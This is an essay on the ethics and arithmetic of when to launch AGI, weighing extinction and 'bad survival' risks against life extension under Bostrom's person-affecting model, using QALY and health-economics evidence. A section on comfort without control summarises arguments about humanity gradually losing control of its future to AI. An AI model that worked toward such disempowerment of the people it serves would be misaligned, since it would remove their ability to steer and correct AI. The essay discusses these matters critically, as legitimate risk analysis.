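With ten extra healthy years to trade, the lowest possible answer is −1, given by people who would rather die now than live ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state. Some of them might have given up more years if offered, so *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* treats such an answer as "−1 or lower". Janssen and colleagues report that in an earlier survey that allowed answers down to −2, nine respondents (11%) rated one very severe state below −1.

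An older method allowed far lower weights. Respondents compared immediate death with ten years that began in the bad state and ended in full health. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes a survey that measured the answers in steps of three months. If someone was indifferent between immediate death and three months in the bad state followed by nine years and nine months in full health, their answer gave the state a weight of −9.75/0.25, or −39.

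Even that limit came from the survey's design. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) explain in *Time trade-off* that the lowest possible score depends on the smallest unit of time respondents can trade. Steps of one month would have allowed a score of −119. The Canadian researchers replaced each negative score v with v/(1 − v), which turns −1 into −0.5 and −39 into −0.975.

Without a lower limit on scores, a few extreme answers can pull the average far down. If nineteen people give a state 0.5 and one gives it −39, the average is about −1.5. But Schneider calls the usual limit of −1 rather arbitrary, and researchers also disagree about whether negative scores measure severity at all. Some studies found that the average negative score hardly changes as health states get worse. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, suggest that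 this is because people start giving negative scores at different levels of severity. As states get worse, more people give scores just below 0, which offsets the falling scores of those who were already negative.

If weights for life after AGI couldn't go below −1, one ordinary year could make up for a year of the worst treatment imaginable. At a weight of −20, a person would give up ten years of ordinary life to avoid six months of the bad life. Many people might make that trade if the six months were torture. No survey supports a weight of −20, but surveys that stop at −1 can't rule it out.

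### A launch with three outcomes

The following calculation adds bad survival to the launch-or-never rule. Let x be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and y the chance that everyone survives but lives at a negative weight of −b. People have 40 years at a weight of 1 without AGI, and 1,400 years at a weight of 2 after a success. Bad survival also lasts 1,400 years. Launching is better than never launching if

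(1 − x − y) × 2 × 1,400 − y × b × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 2,800 and moving the terms around gives

x + (1 + b/2) × y < 0.986

If bad survival has a quality weight of −2, launching is better when x + 2y is below 0.986, where x is the probability of extinction and y is the probability of bad survival. If the weight is −20, launching is better when x + 11y is below 0.986, so each percentage point of bad survival counts as much as eleven points of extinction risk. A 9% chance of bad survival then cancels the gain from launching, even if the launch could not kill anyone.

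The table shows the highest chance of bad survival at which launching still breaks even. The first row uses the worst score in the new British formula, and the last row uses the lowest possible answer in the Canadian survey.

| Weight of bad survival | No risk of extinction | 50% risk of extinction | 90% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.57 | 76.7% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| −1 | 65.7% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
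| −2 | 49.3% | 24.3% | 4.3% |
| −20 | 9.0% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| −39 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

With a lowest possible score of −1, an analyst could accept a chance of bad survival seven times as high as with a lowest possible score of −20.

The weight for a good outcome also becomes important, though it hardly mattered with only two outcomes and lives of 1,400 years. With a weight of −20 for bad survival and no risk of extinction, the highest acceptable chance of bad survival is 4.6% if life after a success is as good as now, 9.0% if it is twice as good and 33% if it is ten times as good. But any technology that made life ten times as good by intensifying pleasure could presumably intensify pain too.

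Longer lives do not make the gamble safer. Even if people lived forever after a launch, the limit at a weight of −20 would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%, because the bad future would last longer too. If the bad future lasted only 40 years, the limit would be 77%. The worst cases therefore require a ruler who uses the new medicine to keep victims alive. Discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit from 9.0% to 6.6%.

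Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely bad survival is. In Gooen's earlier model, bad survival was about two-thirds as likely as good survival. At those odds, the bad futures would cancel out the good ones if a bad year did about 1.6 times as much harm as a good year did good.

Bad survival can also change the best launch date. Suppose one failed launch in ten leads to survival at a quality of −20 and the other nine lead to extinction. The average loss from a failed launch is then twice the loss from extinction alone. In the worked case with 3% discounting and a quality ratio of 2, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 13.3 years.

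That assumes safety work reduces both dangers equally fast. If near misses tend to end in servitude, some safety work might make extinction less likely but servitude more likely. Cutting the risk of extinction from 50% to 40% would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of survival at −20 by more than 0.9 percentage points, unless it also made success more likely by preventing other kinds of failure.

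The 0.9 figure already accounts for the rise of about nine points in the chance of success. Some of the other failures are milder ones in which people live comfortably but no longer decide their own future.

### What is comfort without control worth?

People could lose control of their future without anyone treating them cruelly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that steady improvements in AI could cause this without a sudden takeover. Institutions now have to serve people to some extent because they depend on human participation. If machines replaced that participation, institutions would have less reason to serve people. AI would also give states more influence over culture and behaviour and make resistance harder to organise. Making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

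*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. Many small decisions to hand tasks to AI could erode that capacity, even if each decision is sensible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says people might remain numerous and prosperous after losing this control, and counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence.

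The quality weight for a comfortable life without control over the future depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain matter, the weight could be 2 or more. If welfare means getting what one wants, the weight depends on how much people want a say in their future, and on whether it matters if an AI has trained them not to want one. If freedom is good in itself, the weight is lower, but friendship, health and enjoyment would still count. Most people today have almost no individual influence over where humanity is heading, so humanity's loss of control might barely affect their daily lives.

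Without discounting, the choice between these theories hardly affects the result. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is better than one of 40 as long as each year is worth more than 3% of a year now. Launching would therefore be the better choice under the model even if permanent loss of control were certain, a conclusion many people would surely reject. With 3% discounting, launching is better only if each year is worth at least 56% of a year now, and someone who cares a great deal about freedom might well value a year without control at less than that.

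Control also protects people's comfort, since people who have lost control can do little if their treatment gets worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this loss of control could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources. If powerless people faced an extra 1% chance of extinction each year, their life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 93. With 3% discounting, launching would be the better choice only if each of those years were worth at least 74% of a year now.

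## Is a year worth as much when a life lasts centuries?

Apart from discounting, the calculations so far have followed the QALY method and treated the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the fortieth. Few people's preferences are that simple. Someone who values each extra century less than the one before should accept less risk for a very long life.

### When do QALYs match what people want?

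Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for QALYs to represent them. They had in mind chronic kidney disease and coronary artery disease. Bostrom's surgical patient has coronary artery disease.

For QALYs to represent a person's preferences, the gambles they would take with their health must not depend on how long they will live, and the gambles they would take with their lifespan must not depend on their health. They must also be willing to give up the same share of any lifespan for better health. Someone who would trade two years out of ten to be rid of diabetes must also trade eight out of forty, and 280 out of 1,400. Finally, they must be risk-neutral over years of life, so that an even chance of dying now or living another 1,400 years is exactly as good to them as 700 years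 for certain.

Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that the QALY model follows almost entirely from risk neutrality. If a person is risk-neutral over years in a given state of health, the value they place on those years rises in a straight line with their number, and the line is steeper for better health. Living for zero years is the same in any state of health, so all the lines start from the same point. If that point is set at zero, the value of a life is its length multiplied by the slope of the line, which is the quality weight. The other conditions then follow.

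The proof also works in reverse, so anyone who rejects risk neutrality has to reject QALYs as an exact measure of what people prefer. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that most people are not risk-neutral over years and conclude that QALYs are "at best" an approximation, usable where people don't depart too far from risk neutrality. The approximation may fail for a choice as extreme as one between 40 years and 1,400.

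### What the experiments found

Bleichrodt and Johannesson, in *The Validity of QALYs*, tested the other two conditions on 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam. The students imagined living with back pain or rheumatism for 10 years, and then for 30, and said how many healthy years would be equally good in each case. Only 23% gave up exactly the same share of years both times. But the students had never faced such a choice, and they could mark a range of answers they found it hard to decide between. Allowing for those ranges, up to 90% may have met the condition. The evidence that they valued quality independently of length was weaker. Exactly 13% of the students' answers met that condition without the ranges, and at most 76% did with them.

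*Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* reports a much larger online survey that found evidence against a constant share. Its 5,367 respondents chose between longer lives with health problems and shorter lives without them, and their answers fitted a curve better than a straight line. Several older studies also found that people give up a larger share of their time when they have more of it. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, about a quarter of the people in a 1988 study by Miyamoto and Eraker would give up no time for better health when the lifespan was short.

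Risk neutrality has done worst in tests. Bleichrodt and Johannesson list several studies that rejected it and one in which it held for the average respondent but for few individuals. Doctor and colleagues (2004) likewise report that tests of the standard QALY model have generally had negative results. The failure also affects quality weights estimated by the time trade-off method, because that method assumes risk neutrality, as Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues point out in *The Zero-Condition*.

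Some preferences do not fit any constant quality weight, because a person's attitude to a state of health can change with the time they spend in it. In 1982 Sutherland and colleagues introduced the idea of a "maximal endurable time", the longest that someone would want to live in a bad state of health. A person might prefer five years in severe pain to dying now, but prefer dying after five years to carrying on for twenty. A positive weight for severe pain would make twenty years better than five, and a negative weight would make five years worse than dying now.

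None of this is direct evidence about lives of many centuries. A 2003 test by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellán used lifespans of 13 to 38 years, and 1,400 years is about 37 times the longest of them.

### Bostrom's curve

Bostrom accepts that most people probably value extra years less when they already have many. He observes that few would bet their lives on a coin that doubles their remaining years if it lands heads and kills them if it lands tails. To allow for this, he replaces x, a person's total of discounted QALYs, with

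u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

γ sets how strongly the curve bends. At γ = 0 the curve is a straight line and the person is risk-neutral. As γ rises towards 1, later QALYs add less. Dividing by 1−γ only changes the units.

His main value for γ is 0.26. With that value, ten more years are worth about 38% as much to someone who would otherwise live 1,390 years as to someone who would otherwise live 30. A life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much.

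Experiments have measured how the worth of a life grows with its length. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility*, found that each added year adds less, using a method that still works if people do not follow expected value when they gamble. Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *Towards a Better QALY Model* (2006), asked people to value 43 chronic health states and used the answers to predict how they would value lives in which health changes over time. A power curve, the kind Bostrom uses, predicted those values clearly better than a straight line or an exponential curve did, and the best-fitting power was 0.65.

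Bostrom considers powers from 0.65 to 0.85 plausible and chooses 0.74 as his medium value, which makes γ 0.26. The best power in the 2006 study gives a γ of 0.35, his high case. That study therefore supports somewhat more caution than his main results show.

In the worked case with 3% discounting and a quality ratio of 2, the curve lengthens the best wait before launch from 6.7 to 8.4 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 21%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years. Waiting becomes more attractive because the curve makes the first few years the most valuable, and people would lose even those if an immediate launch failed.

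What "twice as good" means also depends on whether quality is counted before or after the curve is applied. Bostrom multiplies years by quality first, so doubling the quality of a life has the same effect as doubling its length. Bleichrodt and Johannesson explain that this is right for weights from the time trade-off, but that weights from the standard gamble should be applied after the curve. With a power of 0.74, a time trade-off weight of 0.8 for diabetes corresponds to a standard gamble weight of 0.85, which helps explain why the standard gamble tends to give higher scores. Similarly, a life that is twice as good in Bostrom's model is only 1.67 times as good if we measure quality by the risks people would take for it.

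### How much curvature would change the answer?

For the choice between launching now and never launching, with no discounting and no change in quality, the break-even risk becomes

1 − (1/35)^(1−γ)

For each value of γ, the table shows this risk and the best wait in the worked case, which does include discounting and a quality ratio of 2. The waits for γ up to 0.35 are Bostrom's, and the last two come from his formula.

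| γ | Value of 1,400 years relative to 40 | Break-even risk, launch now or never | Best wait in the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 times | 97% | 6.7 years |
| 0.15 | 21 times | 95% | 7.7 years |
| 0.26 | 14 times | 93% | 8.4 years |
| 0.35 | 10 times | 90% | 9.0 years |
| 0.5 | 5.9 times | 83% | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 1.4 times | 30% | about 12 years |

Within the range of γ that Bostrom takes from health economics, the curve barely affects the result when the choice is to launch or never launch. The break-even risk would fall to 50% only if γ were about 0.8, more than twice his highest value. The best wait before launching changes less, and even when γ is 0.9 it is only about six years longer than for someone who is risk-neutral.

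Readers can estimate their own γ by asking what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance to double their remaining years. With a γ of 0.26, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 40% for a chance at 80 years, which seems very high. Someone who would accept at most 10% has a γ of about 0.85, and their break-even risk for a life of 1,400 years is about 42%. If most people are that cautious about their own lives, the experiments behind the 0.26 value are a poor guide to how they would feel about launching AGI.

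Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, on which extra QALYs eventually add almost nothing. With his settings, even an endless life is worth no more than 250 QALYs. The best wait in the worked case is 7.4 years, a year less than with the power curve. The ceiling has a larger effect on the undiscounted choice between launching and never launching. In that choice, the break-even risk cannot exceed 85% however long people live, whereas on a power curve with γ below 1, a long enough life can justify almost any risk.

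At a γ of 1 or more, the power curve gives dying today a value of minus infinity, so no risk is worth taking. This happens because Bostrom's total counts only the years ahead, and a person who dies now has none. If the curve covered a whole life, a 30-year-old who died today would have had 30 years, and their break-even risk at a γ of 0.9 would be 81% instead of 30%. The experiments were about years still to come, which favours Bostrom's choice. But someone who thinks that later years add less because a person has already had a good life seems to be counting the whole life, and that view supports much less caution than the table suggests.

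### Counting impatience twice

An experiment that finds diminishing value in added years of life may be measuring impatience. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that people who discount later years will look risk-averse about years of life even if they are risk-neutral about discounted years. For example, someone who values the second decade less than the first will choose ten certain years over an even chance of twenty years or none.

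Over a few decades, the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose someone has an even chance of dying now or living for 30 more years. They would find this as good as 11.8 years for certain with a γ of 0.26 and no discounting, or 11.7 years with 3% discounting and no curve.

The explanations lead to very different choices when lives last many centuries. The person with the curve would need at least 549 certain years to give up an even chance of dying now or living 1,400 years, while the person who discounts would accept 23. If life after AGI is twice as good as now, the break-even risk is 96% for the person with the curve and 72% for the person who discounts.

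Bostrom applies the curve to totals that he has already discounted at 3%, which lowers the break-even risk to 61%. The experiments he cites estimated the curve from undiscounted years of life. If part of the bend they found was impatience, his model counts that impatience twice and makes people too cautious. If 0.26 is too low, the error runs the other way. Questions about lifespans of 200 or 500 years could help show how much of the bend is impatience, though people might find them hard to answer.

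### Averages and actual lifetimes

Bostrom's formula is also odd in how it treats risk. It first works out the average number of discounted QALYs that people would get if the launch succeeded, and the average if it failed, and only then applies the curve. It therefore treats the launch as a gamble, but not the date on which each person would die of other causes. If one person survived the launch and died in an accident a year later, while a neighbour lived for 3,000 years, the formula would give both the average.

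Without discounting, applying the curve to each lifetime separately instead of to the average lifetime makes no difference to the launch-or-never choice. When the yearly risk of death is constant, lifetimes are spread around their average in the same proportions whether the average is 40 years or 1,400. The value of both options therefore falls by the same percentage, about 8% at a γ of 0.26, and the break-even risk stays at 93%.

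Applying the curve to each person's own lifetime shortens the best wait before launch in the worked case from about 8.4 years to about 7.6. People who die while waiting lose everything AGI would have given them, and a cautious person should worry about that as much as about a failed launch. Bostrom's version treats those deaths as a small loss shared evenly across the population, which makes waiting look safer than it is for any one person. This shortcut slightly weakens his case for moving quickly.

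### Are seventy years enough?

Some people think that a long life has a natural limit, as well as being worth less per year. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, because it treats a person as a cup that can hold only so much life. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. He distinguishes it from the fair innings argument, which is about how to share health care fairly between people.

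The full cup view would overturn much of the case for launching AGI. A 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 anyway would gain no valuable years from it, only a better life during the next forty. The break-even risks would be the same as with no life extension, ranging from zero if life were no better than now to 90% if it were ten times as good. The quality weight would therefore matter a great deal again. Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would be significantly later on this view.

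The result depends on years after 70 adding almost no value. If they counted for a tenth as much as earlier years, 1,400 more years would be worth 176 full-value years to the 30-year-old, and the break-even risk would be 77%, even with no improvement in quality. If they counted for a hundredth as much, the break-even risk would be 25%.

Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He argues that these problems show only that people gain little from living past seventy in present conditions. If AGI restored their health and their friends and relatives also lived on, he sees no reason why extra years should lose their value at a particular age.

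He also cites Tsevat and colleagues' study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most a month of a year of life for excellent health. These patients still valued their time, even in the conditions that are supposed to make further life unappealing. This is good evidence against a strict version of the full cup view, which implies that they should have given up most of the year without much regret. It is weak evidence about longer lives, because the earlier experiments showed that people are especially unwilling to trade time when they have little left. A patient who wouldn't give up more than a month of a year at 85 might feel differently about a choice between 400 years and 500.

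Many people may hold something like the full cup view without having a theory about it. A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper commented that societies give no priority to extreme longevity and often treat the wish for it as a neurosis of the very rich. The reader asked which model showed the trade-off if life extension had almost no value. The closest is Bostrom's case with a gain of only twenty years. But people who are indifferent to immortality still take their children to the doctor, and their lack of interest in living to 1,000 may partly reflect a belief that it is impossible.

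### Would a very long life become tedious?

Bostrom's reply assumes that healthy people would go on finding life worthwhile. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* that they would eventually stop finding it so. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir of life has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

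Williams thought that death is bad because it prevents people from satisfying what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. These desires give people a reason to go on living, whereas people want food or comfort only on the condition that they will be alive anyway. But a person with a fixed character would eventually run out of categorical desires, since only so many things can matter to someone of that character. If the person's character changed enough to supply new desires, it would be unclear why the earlier person should look forward to satisfying them.

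John Martin Fischer argued in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures do not wear out. Some are worth having only once or a few times, such as climbing a mountain to prove that one can. Others, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, stay enjoyable as long as people leave enough time between them, and a long life could contain a rotating mixture of these. Critics can reply that such a life may be pleasant without giving anyone much reason to want another century of it. Even then, its pleasantness would be enough for a positive quality weight on a view of welfare that counts how life feels.

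Samuel Scheffler reached a conclusion close to Williams's for a different reason in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He argued that much of what people value depends on having limited time. Choosing a career or a partner matters partly because nobody can try them all. This argument is a stronger objection to immortality than to Bostrom's scenario, in which everyone still dies eventually and could die in any year.

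Even if Williams was right, the effect on the model depends on when boredom sets in. If life after AGI were as good as it is now for three hundred years and worth nothing after that, a person could expect about 270 worthwhile years, allowing for the chance of dying earlier, and the break-even risk would be 85%. If boredom set in after one century, the break-even risk would be 59%. These figures assume that a bored person could choose to die, as Elina does, so the later years never count as negative. Boredom would then set a maximal endurable time for a good life instead of a painful one. Boredom could be much worse in a world that forced people to stay alive.

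Nobody knows when a healthy person would become bored with life, because nobody has stayed healthy for even 130 years. Old people who say they have had enough are usually also ill or bereaved, which is Bostrom's point about the full cup. Changing people so that they do not get bored might help, but it raises the other half of Williams's argument, which is about whether they would still be the same people.

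### Would it still be the same person?

Most people at seventy have forgotten much of what they did at twenty and want different things. After a thousand years, someone might share no memories, plans or opinions with the person who lived through the launch. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that such links matter more in survival than whether the later person is strictly the same one. He distinguished direct psychological connections, such as remembering an event or carrying out an earlier intention, from overlapping chains of these connections. A chain could stretch across a thousand years even if no direct connection did. Because direct connections weaken over time, Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's distant future.

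In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan uses a related idea to explain why death is bad. On most accounts, death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would have had. McMahan discounts that loss more heavily the weaker the psychological connection between the person at death and the later self who would have enjoyed that life. This helps to explain why many people think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than the death of a newborn, who loses more years but has almost no psychological connection to them. The same reasoning would reduce the benefit to someone alive today of living in the year 3000.

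If connection fades at a steady rate, the fading has the same effect in the model as a discount rate. Suppose connection halves every fifty years, with or without AGI, and people care about their future in proportion to that connection, with no other discounting. With no improvement in quality, the launch-or-never break-even risk then falls from 97% to about 62%. Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% corresponds to connection halving every 23 years, so his discounted results already allow for a fairly rapid loss of concern, although he describes the rate as pure time preference.

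The two kinds of discounting have different justifications. Parfit, like many philosophers, rejected pure time preference. On his view, someone who would change little in a century should care about their life a century from now almost as much as about their life now. AGI might strengthen the psychological connection between a person's present and future selves, for instance by improving their memory.

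One objection is that the later person would not consider their own life less important. Someone who is 900 years old and looking forward to next week has as much to lose as anyone alive now. Parfit gave the example of a boy who starts smoking without caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. He suggested that people should treat such great imprudence as morally wrong, since the boy's future self is in some ways like another person. A government deciding about AGI could reason the same way and give distant years their full weight, even if the people who will live them don't care much about them today.

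That answer creates a difficulty for a person-affecting calculation. If a 900-year-old matters in the way another person would, it is not obvious why their years should count when those of people born after the launch do not. Bostrom can reply that the 900-year-old is the same human being as someone alive at the launch. But on Parfit's view, identity alone gives no one a reason to care about the future, so Bostrom would need another reason to treat existing people as special.

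Faster change would make the problem worse. If AGI let people redesign their minds, the connection might fade at 3% a year afterwards, compared with 1% a year in ordinary life. With no other discounting, the break-even risk would then be only 12% if life were no better than now, and 56% if it were twice as good. The changes most likely to make life very good, such as altering how the brain produces pleasure, might also weaken the connection most.

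## Whose life years count, and do all count equally?

Bostrom's model averages the expected QALYs of everyone now alive. It gives a year the same value whether a child or a centenarian lives it, and gives no value to years lived by people born after the decision. Health economists and philosophers have challenged both rules. Changing the weights among people now alive moves the best launch date by a few years, while counting future people can justify waiting for decades.

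### One fate for everyone, or death for most

A gamble with a 97% chance of extinction counts the same in Bostrom's average as the certain death of 97% of people. The reader who compared the two also argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse. If 3% of people survived, about 240 million would be left to rebuild, whereas the gamble would most likely leave nobody. The reader concluded that since the certain deaths would plainly be wrong, the gamble must be wrong too.

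The same reasoning applies to the lower risks in Bostrom's later models. With 3% discounting and a quality ratio of 2, launching at the best time carries a 24.7% risk of killing everyone. When life years are averaged, this counts the same as killing about two billion people so that the other six billion can have longer and better lives.

Bostrom replied by distinguishing killing people from allowing technology to advance. He also argued that a lottery would give people equal chances but very unequal lives, and some egalitarians object to that inequality as well. The point about equality has some force, since everyone now alive shares one fate in the gamble. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because a company that launches a system it believes has a one in four chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to advance.

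### Who dies during a wait

The model's constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying is too high for the near future, because most people who die are old. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. His model implies 200 million deaths a year. The true rate for people now alive would rise as they aged, but only slowly over the first decade.

Far fewer people would therefore die during a short wait than his tables imply. In the worked case, a death rate of 0.8% lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to about 11. The launch-or-never figures stay the same because they depend only on life expectancy.

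The best launch date also varies widely with age. An 85-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 10% chance of dying within a year, and on the same assumptions their best wait is three months. A 25-year-old's chance is about 0.1%, and their best wait is 14 years. Present quality of life matters less. At a death rate of 0.8%, someone whose life is half as good as the average would do best to wait about 8 years instead of 11. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict, and says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

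### Who would get the longer lives

All these figures hold only if everyone who survives the launch gets the new medicine. One reader of the forum version doubted this would happen, citing high prices, capture by elites, exclusion of whole countries and slow distribution. In the reader's extreme case, only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy then rises from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the break-even risk falls to roughly one in 80,000.

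Less extreme cases are more troubling, because the average can still look good. Suppose a tenth of the population could expect 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, with no change in quality. The average would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77%. Yet nine people in ten would gain nothing from the launch, and any risk would leave them worse off. In an average, one person's extra 1,360 years offset the loss of all 40 remaining years for 34 other people.

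Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AGI development might benefit more than others, but says such questions are outside his paper's scope. He might reasonably expect treatments to become cheap in a world as rich as the one he describes, but whether they reached everyone would still depend on who controlled them.

### Priority to the worse off

Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. It differs from the idea that people get less out of each extra year or dollar. In Bostrom's example, a poor person would usually get more use out of a hundred-dollar bill than a rich person would. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person, whose life is going worse.

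Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch, because people with bad lives have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick may not live to see a safer attempt. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, according to Bostrom, although their younger populations narrow the gap with rich countries.

His argument holds only if the worse off also benefit. In the example where only a tenth of people get longer lives, counting a year of life ten times as much for the other nine tenths lowers the break-even risk from 77% to 27%. When access is that unequal, giving priority to the badly off is a reason for caution.

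It is also unclear who counts as badly off when lives differ in length. Bostrom considers several answers:

- People with few years left are worse off, which gives priority to the old and favours an earlier launch.
- People who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, which gives priority to the young and favours a later one.
- People whose whole lives will be shorter are worse off, whatever their present age.

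He rejects the idea that years already lived should count against someone. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill them both at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because they have lived fewer years.

He finds total lifespan more plausible and thinks it would also favour the old in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising, today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress, while today's centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. People now around 80 would have the shortest total lives. The pattern is less clear in poor countries because so many people die in infancy.

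These weights can move the best date by several years. An example is a population that is half 85-year-olds and half 25-year-olds, with the death rates above and the other assumptions of the worked case.

| Whose QALYs count double | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 4.5 years |
| The 85-year-olds' | 2.4 years |
| The 25-year-olds' | 7.7 years |

Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without AGI. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how long they actually live, which makes a failed launch look much worse. A child who died in one at age five would have had a shorter life than almost anyone who died of old age during a pause. On this version of prioritarianism, the victims of a failed launch include many of the worst-off people in any possible outcome, so preventing their deaths has a high priority.

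### Have the old had their share?

Health economists call the case for favouring the young the fair innings argument, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in *The Value of Life* (1985). On this argument, everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, often put at seventy years. People who die sooner have missed out on their share, and any years beyond it are a bonus. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the economist Alan Williams proposed building this into the QALY by giving more weight to health gains for people who could expect fewer healthy years over their whole lives, and less to gains for people who had already had a full share.

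Weights of this kind usually favour delaying AGI. An 85-year-old who dies during a pause has had a fair innings, but a failed launch would cut short the lives of billions who have not. Exceptions include a 40-year-old with incurable cancer, who has a strong claim on fairness grounds and good reason to want a quick launch.

The fair innings argument depends on what counts as a normal lifespan. Bostrom remarks that if people usually lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably grow to match. By that standard, someone who died at 85 the year before a successful launch would have missed out on centuries, and fairness would no longer be a reason to give old people less weight. But the higher standard applies only if the launch succeeds, so using it to justify the risk assumes success. Seventy or eighty years therefore seems the better standard for deciding whether to launch.

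### A tenth of one's years for future generations

Even modest concern for people not yet born can change the best launch date a lot. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's simplest timing model, which has no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, and asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch for existing people is after 8 months, which gives them 1,120 expected years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, the launch can wait until year 11. The delay lowers the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%.

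Across the starting risks and rates of safety progress in Bostrom's table, the same sacrifice delays launch by at least four years, and often by ten to twenty. If people were willing to give up half of their expected years, every delay would be at least 28 years. In the 20% case, the delay would be about 38 years, the final risk would be 0.4%, and people now alive could still expect 560 years each.

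An average loss of 10% would be spread very unevenly. In the model, almost a quarter of people die during the 11 years and lose their chance at a longer life, while everyone else gets a safer launch. But the loss comes from the model's high death rate. If 0.8% of people died each year, the best date for existing people alone would also be about 11 years away, and waiting until then would raise their life expectancy from about 1,130 years to about 1,210. At this level of risk, the interests of present and future people are closer than they appear in either Bostrom's table or the commenter's calculation.

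### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, rejected the paper's starting point, which is to ask what is best for existing people alone. He compared this to asking what someone should do if they want to live and do not mind killing others to do so. He called that goal "deeply sociopathic" and no basis for a society's decisions. He also argued that the modelling adds little, because the choice of moral view already settles the answer. If only people now alive matter, and only AGI can save them from death, then of course they should accept enormous risks.

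Habryka also asked what would have happened if earlier generations, who were also going to die, had reasoned this way and staked everything on slim hopes of immortality. Humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. The launch-or-never rule does have this implication, since under it any gamble with more than about a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth taking. No earlier generation had odds like that, but a rule under which they should have taken such a gamble is hard to accept as a guide to policy.

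Bostrom answered that the paper's title makes its limits clear. He also thinks governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, since they spend little on the distant future and often leave debts to their successors. Habryka pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste, and said that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out happy lives. Both have a point, because governments can care about humanity's survival while giving future people much less weight than they give voters.

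Bostrom compared the paper with his earlier work on existential risk, which takes the impersonal view and is even further from how governments make decisions. Philosophers routinely work out what a moral theory implies without endorsing it. Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, or hold some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which competing moral theories share power.

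Habryka complained that the paper keeps dropping the condition, though he did not object to exploring a theory in that way. It calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, when it should add "if only existing people count." This criticism is fair. Another commenter was also right that person-affecting views need not be selfish. A person can devote their life to helping others and still doubt that creating extra happy people helps anyone.

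The 2026 paper is less of a break with Bostrom's earlier work than it looks. In a section of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had already written that person-affecting utilitarians who saw some chance of living long enough to enjoy a far richer future should put more emphasis on the speed of technological development, and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. The 2026 paper quantifies that balance.

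### The case for putting existing people first

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, welcomed the paper and would go further than Bostrom. He thinks policy should usually benefit the billions of people who are alive or soon will be, and that a pause would gravely harm them by delaying medical progress.

Barnett's main argument is that if each of more than 10^23 possible future people has significant moral weight, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison. He considers any theory with that result "ghastly", and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does. He grants that his own case for speeding up AI development depends largely on the risk being low.

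A critic objected that a delayed cure is a lost benefit, not a harm, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. Barnett replied that a government that blocks AI companies by force is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. That comparison holds if the operation threatens nobody else. But a pause is meant for cases where the operation might also kill everyone in the hospital, which would make stopping it easier to justify.

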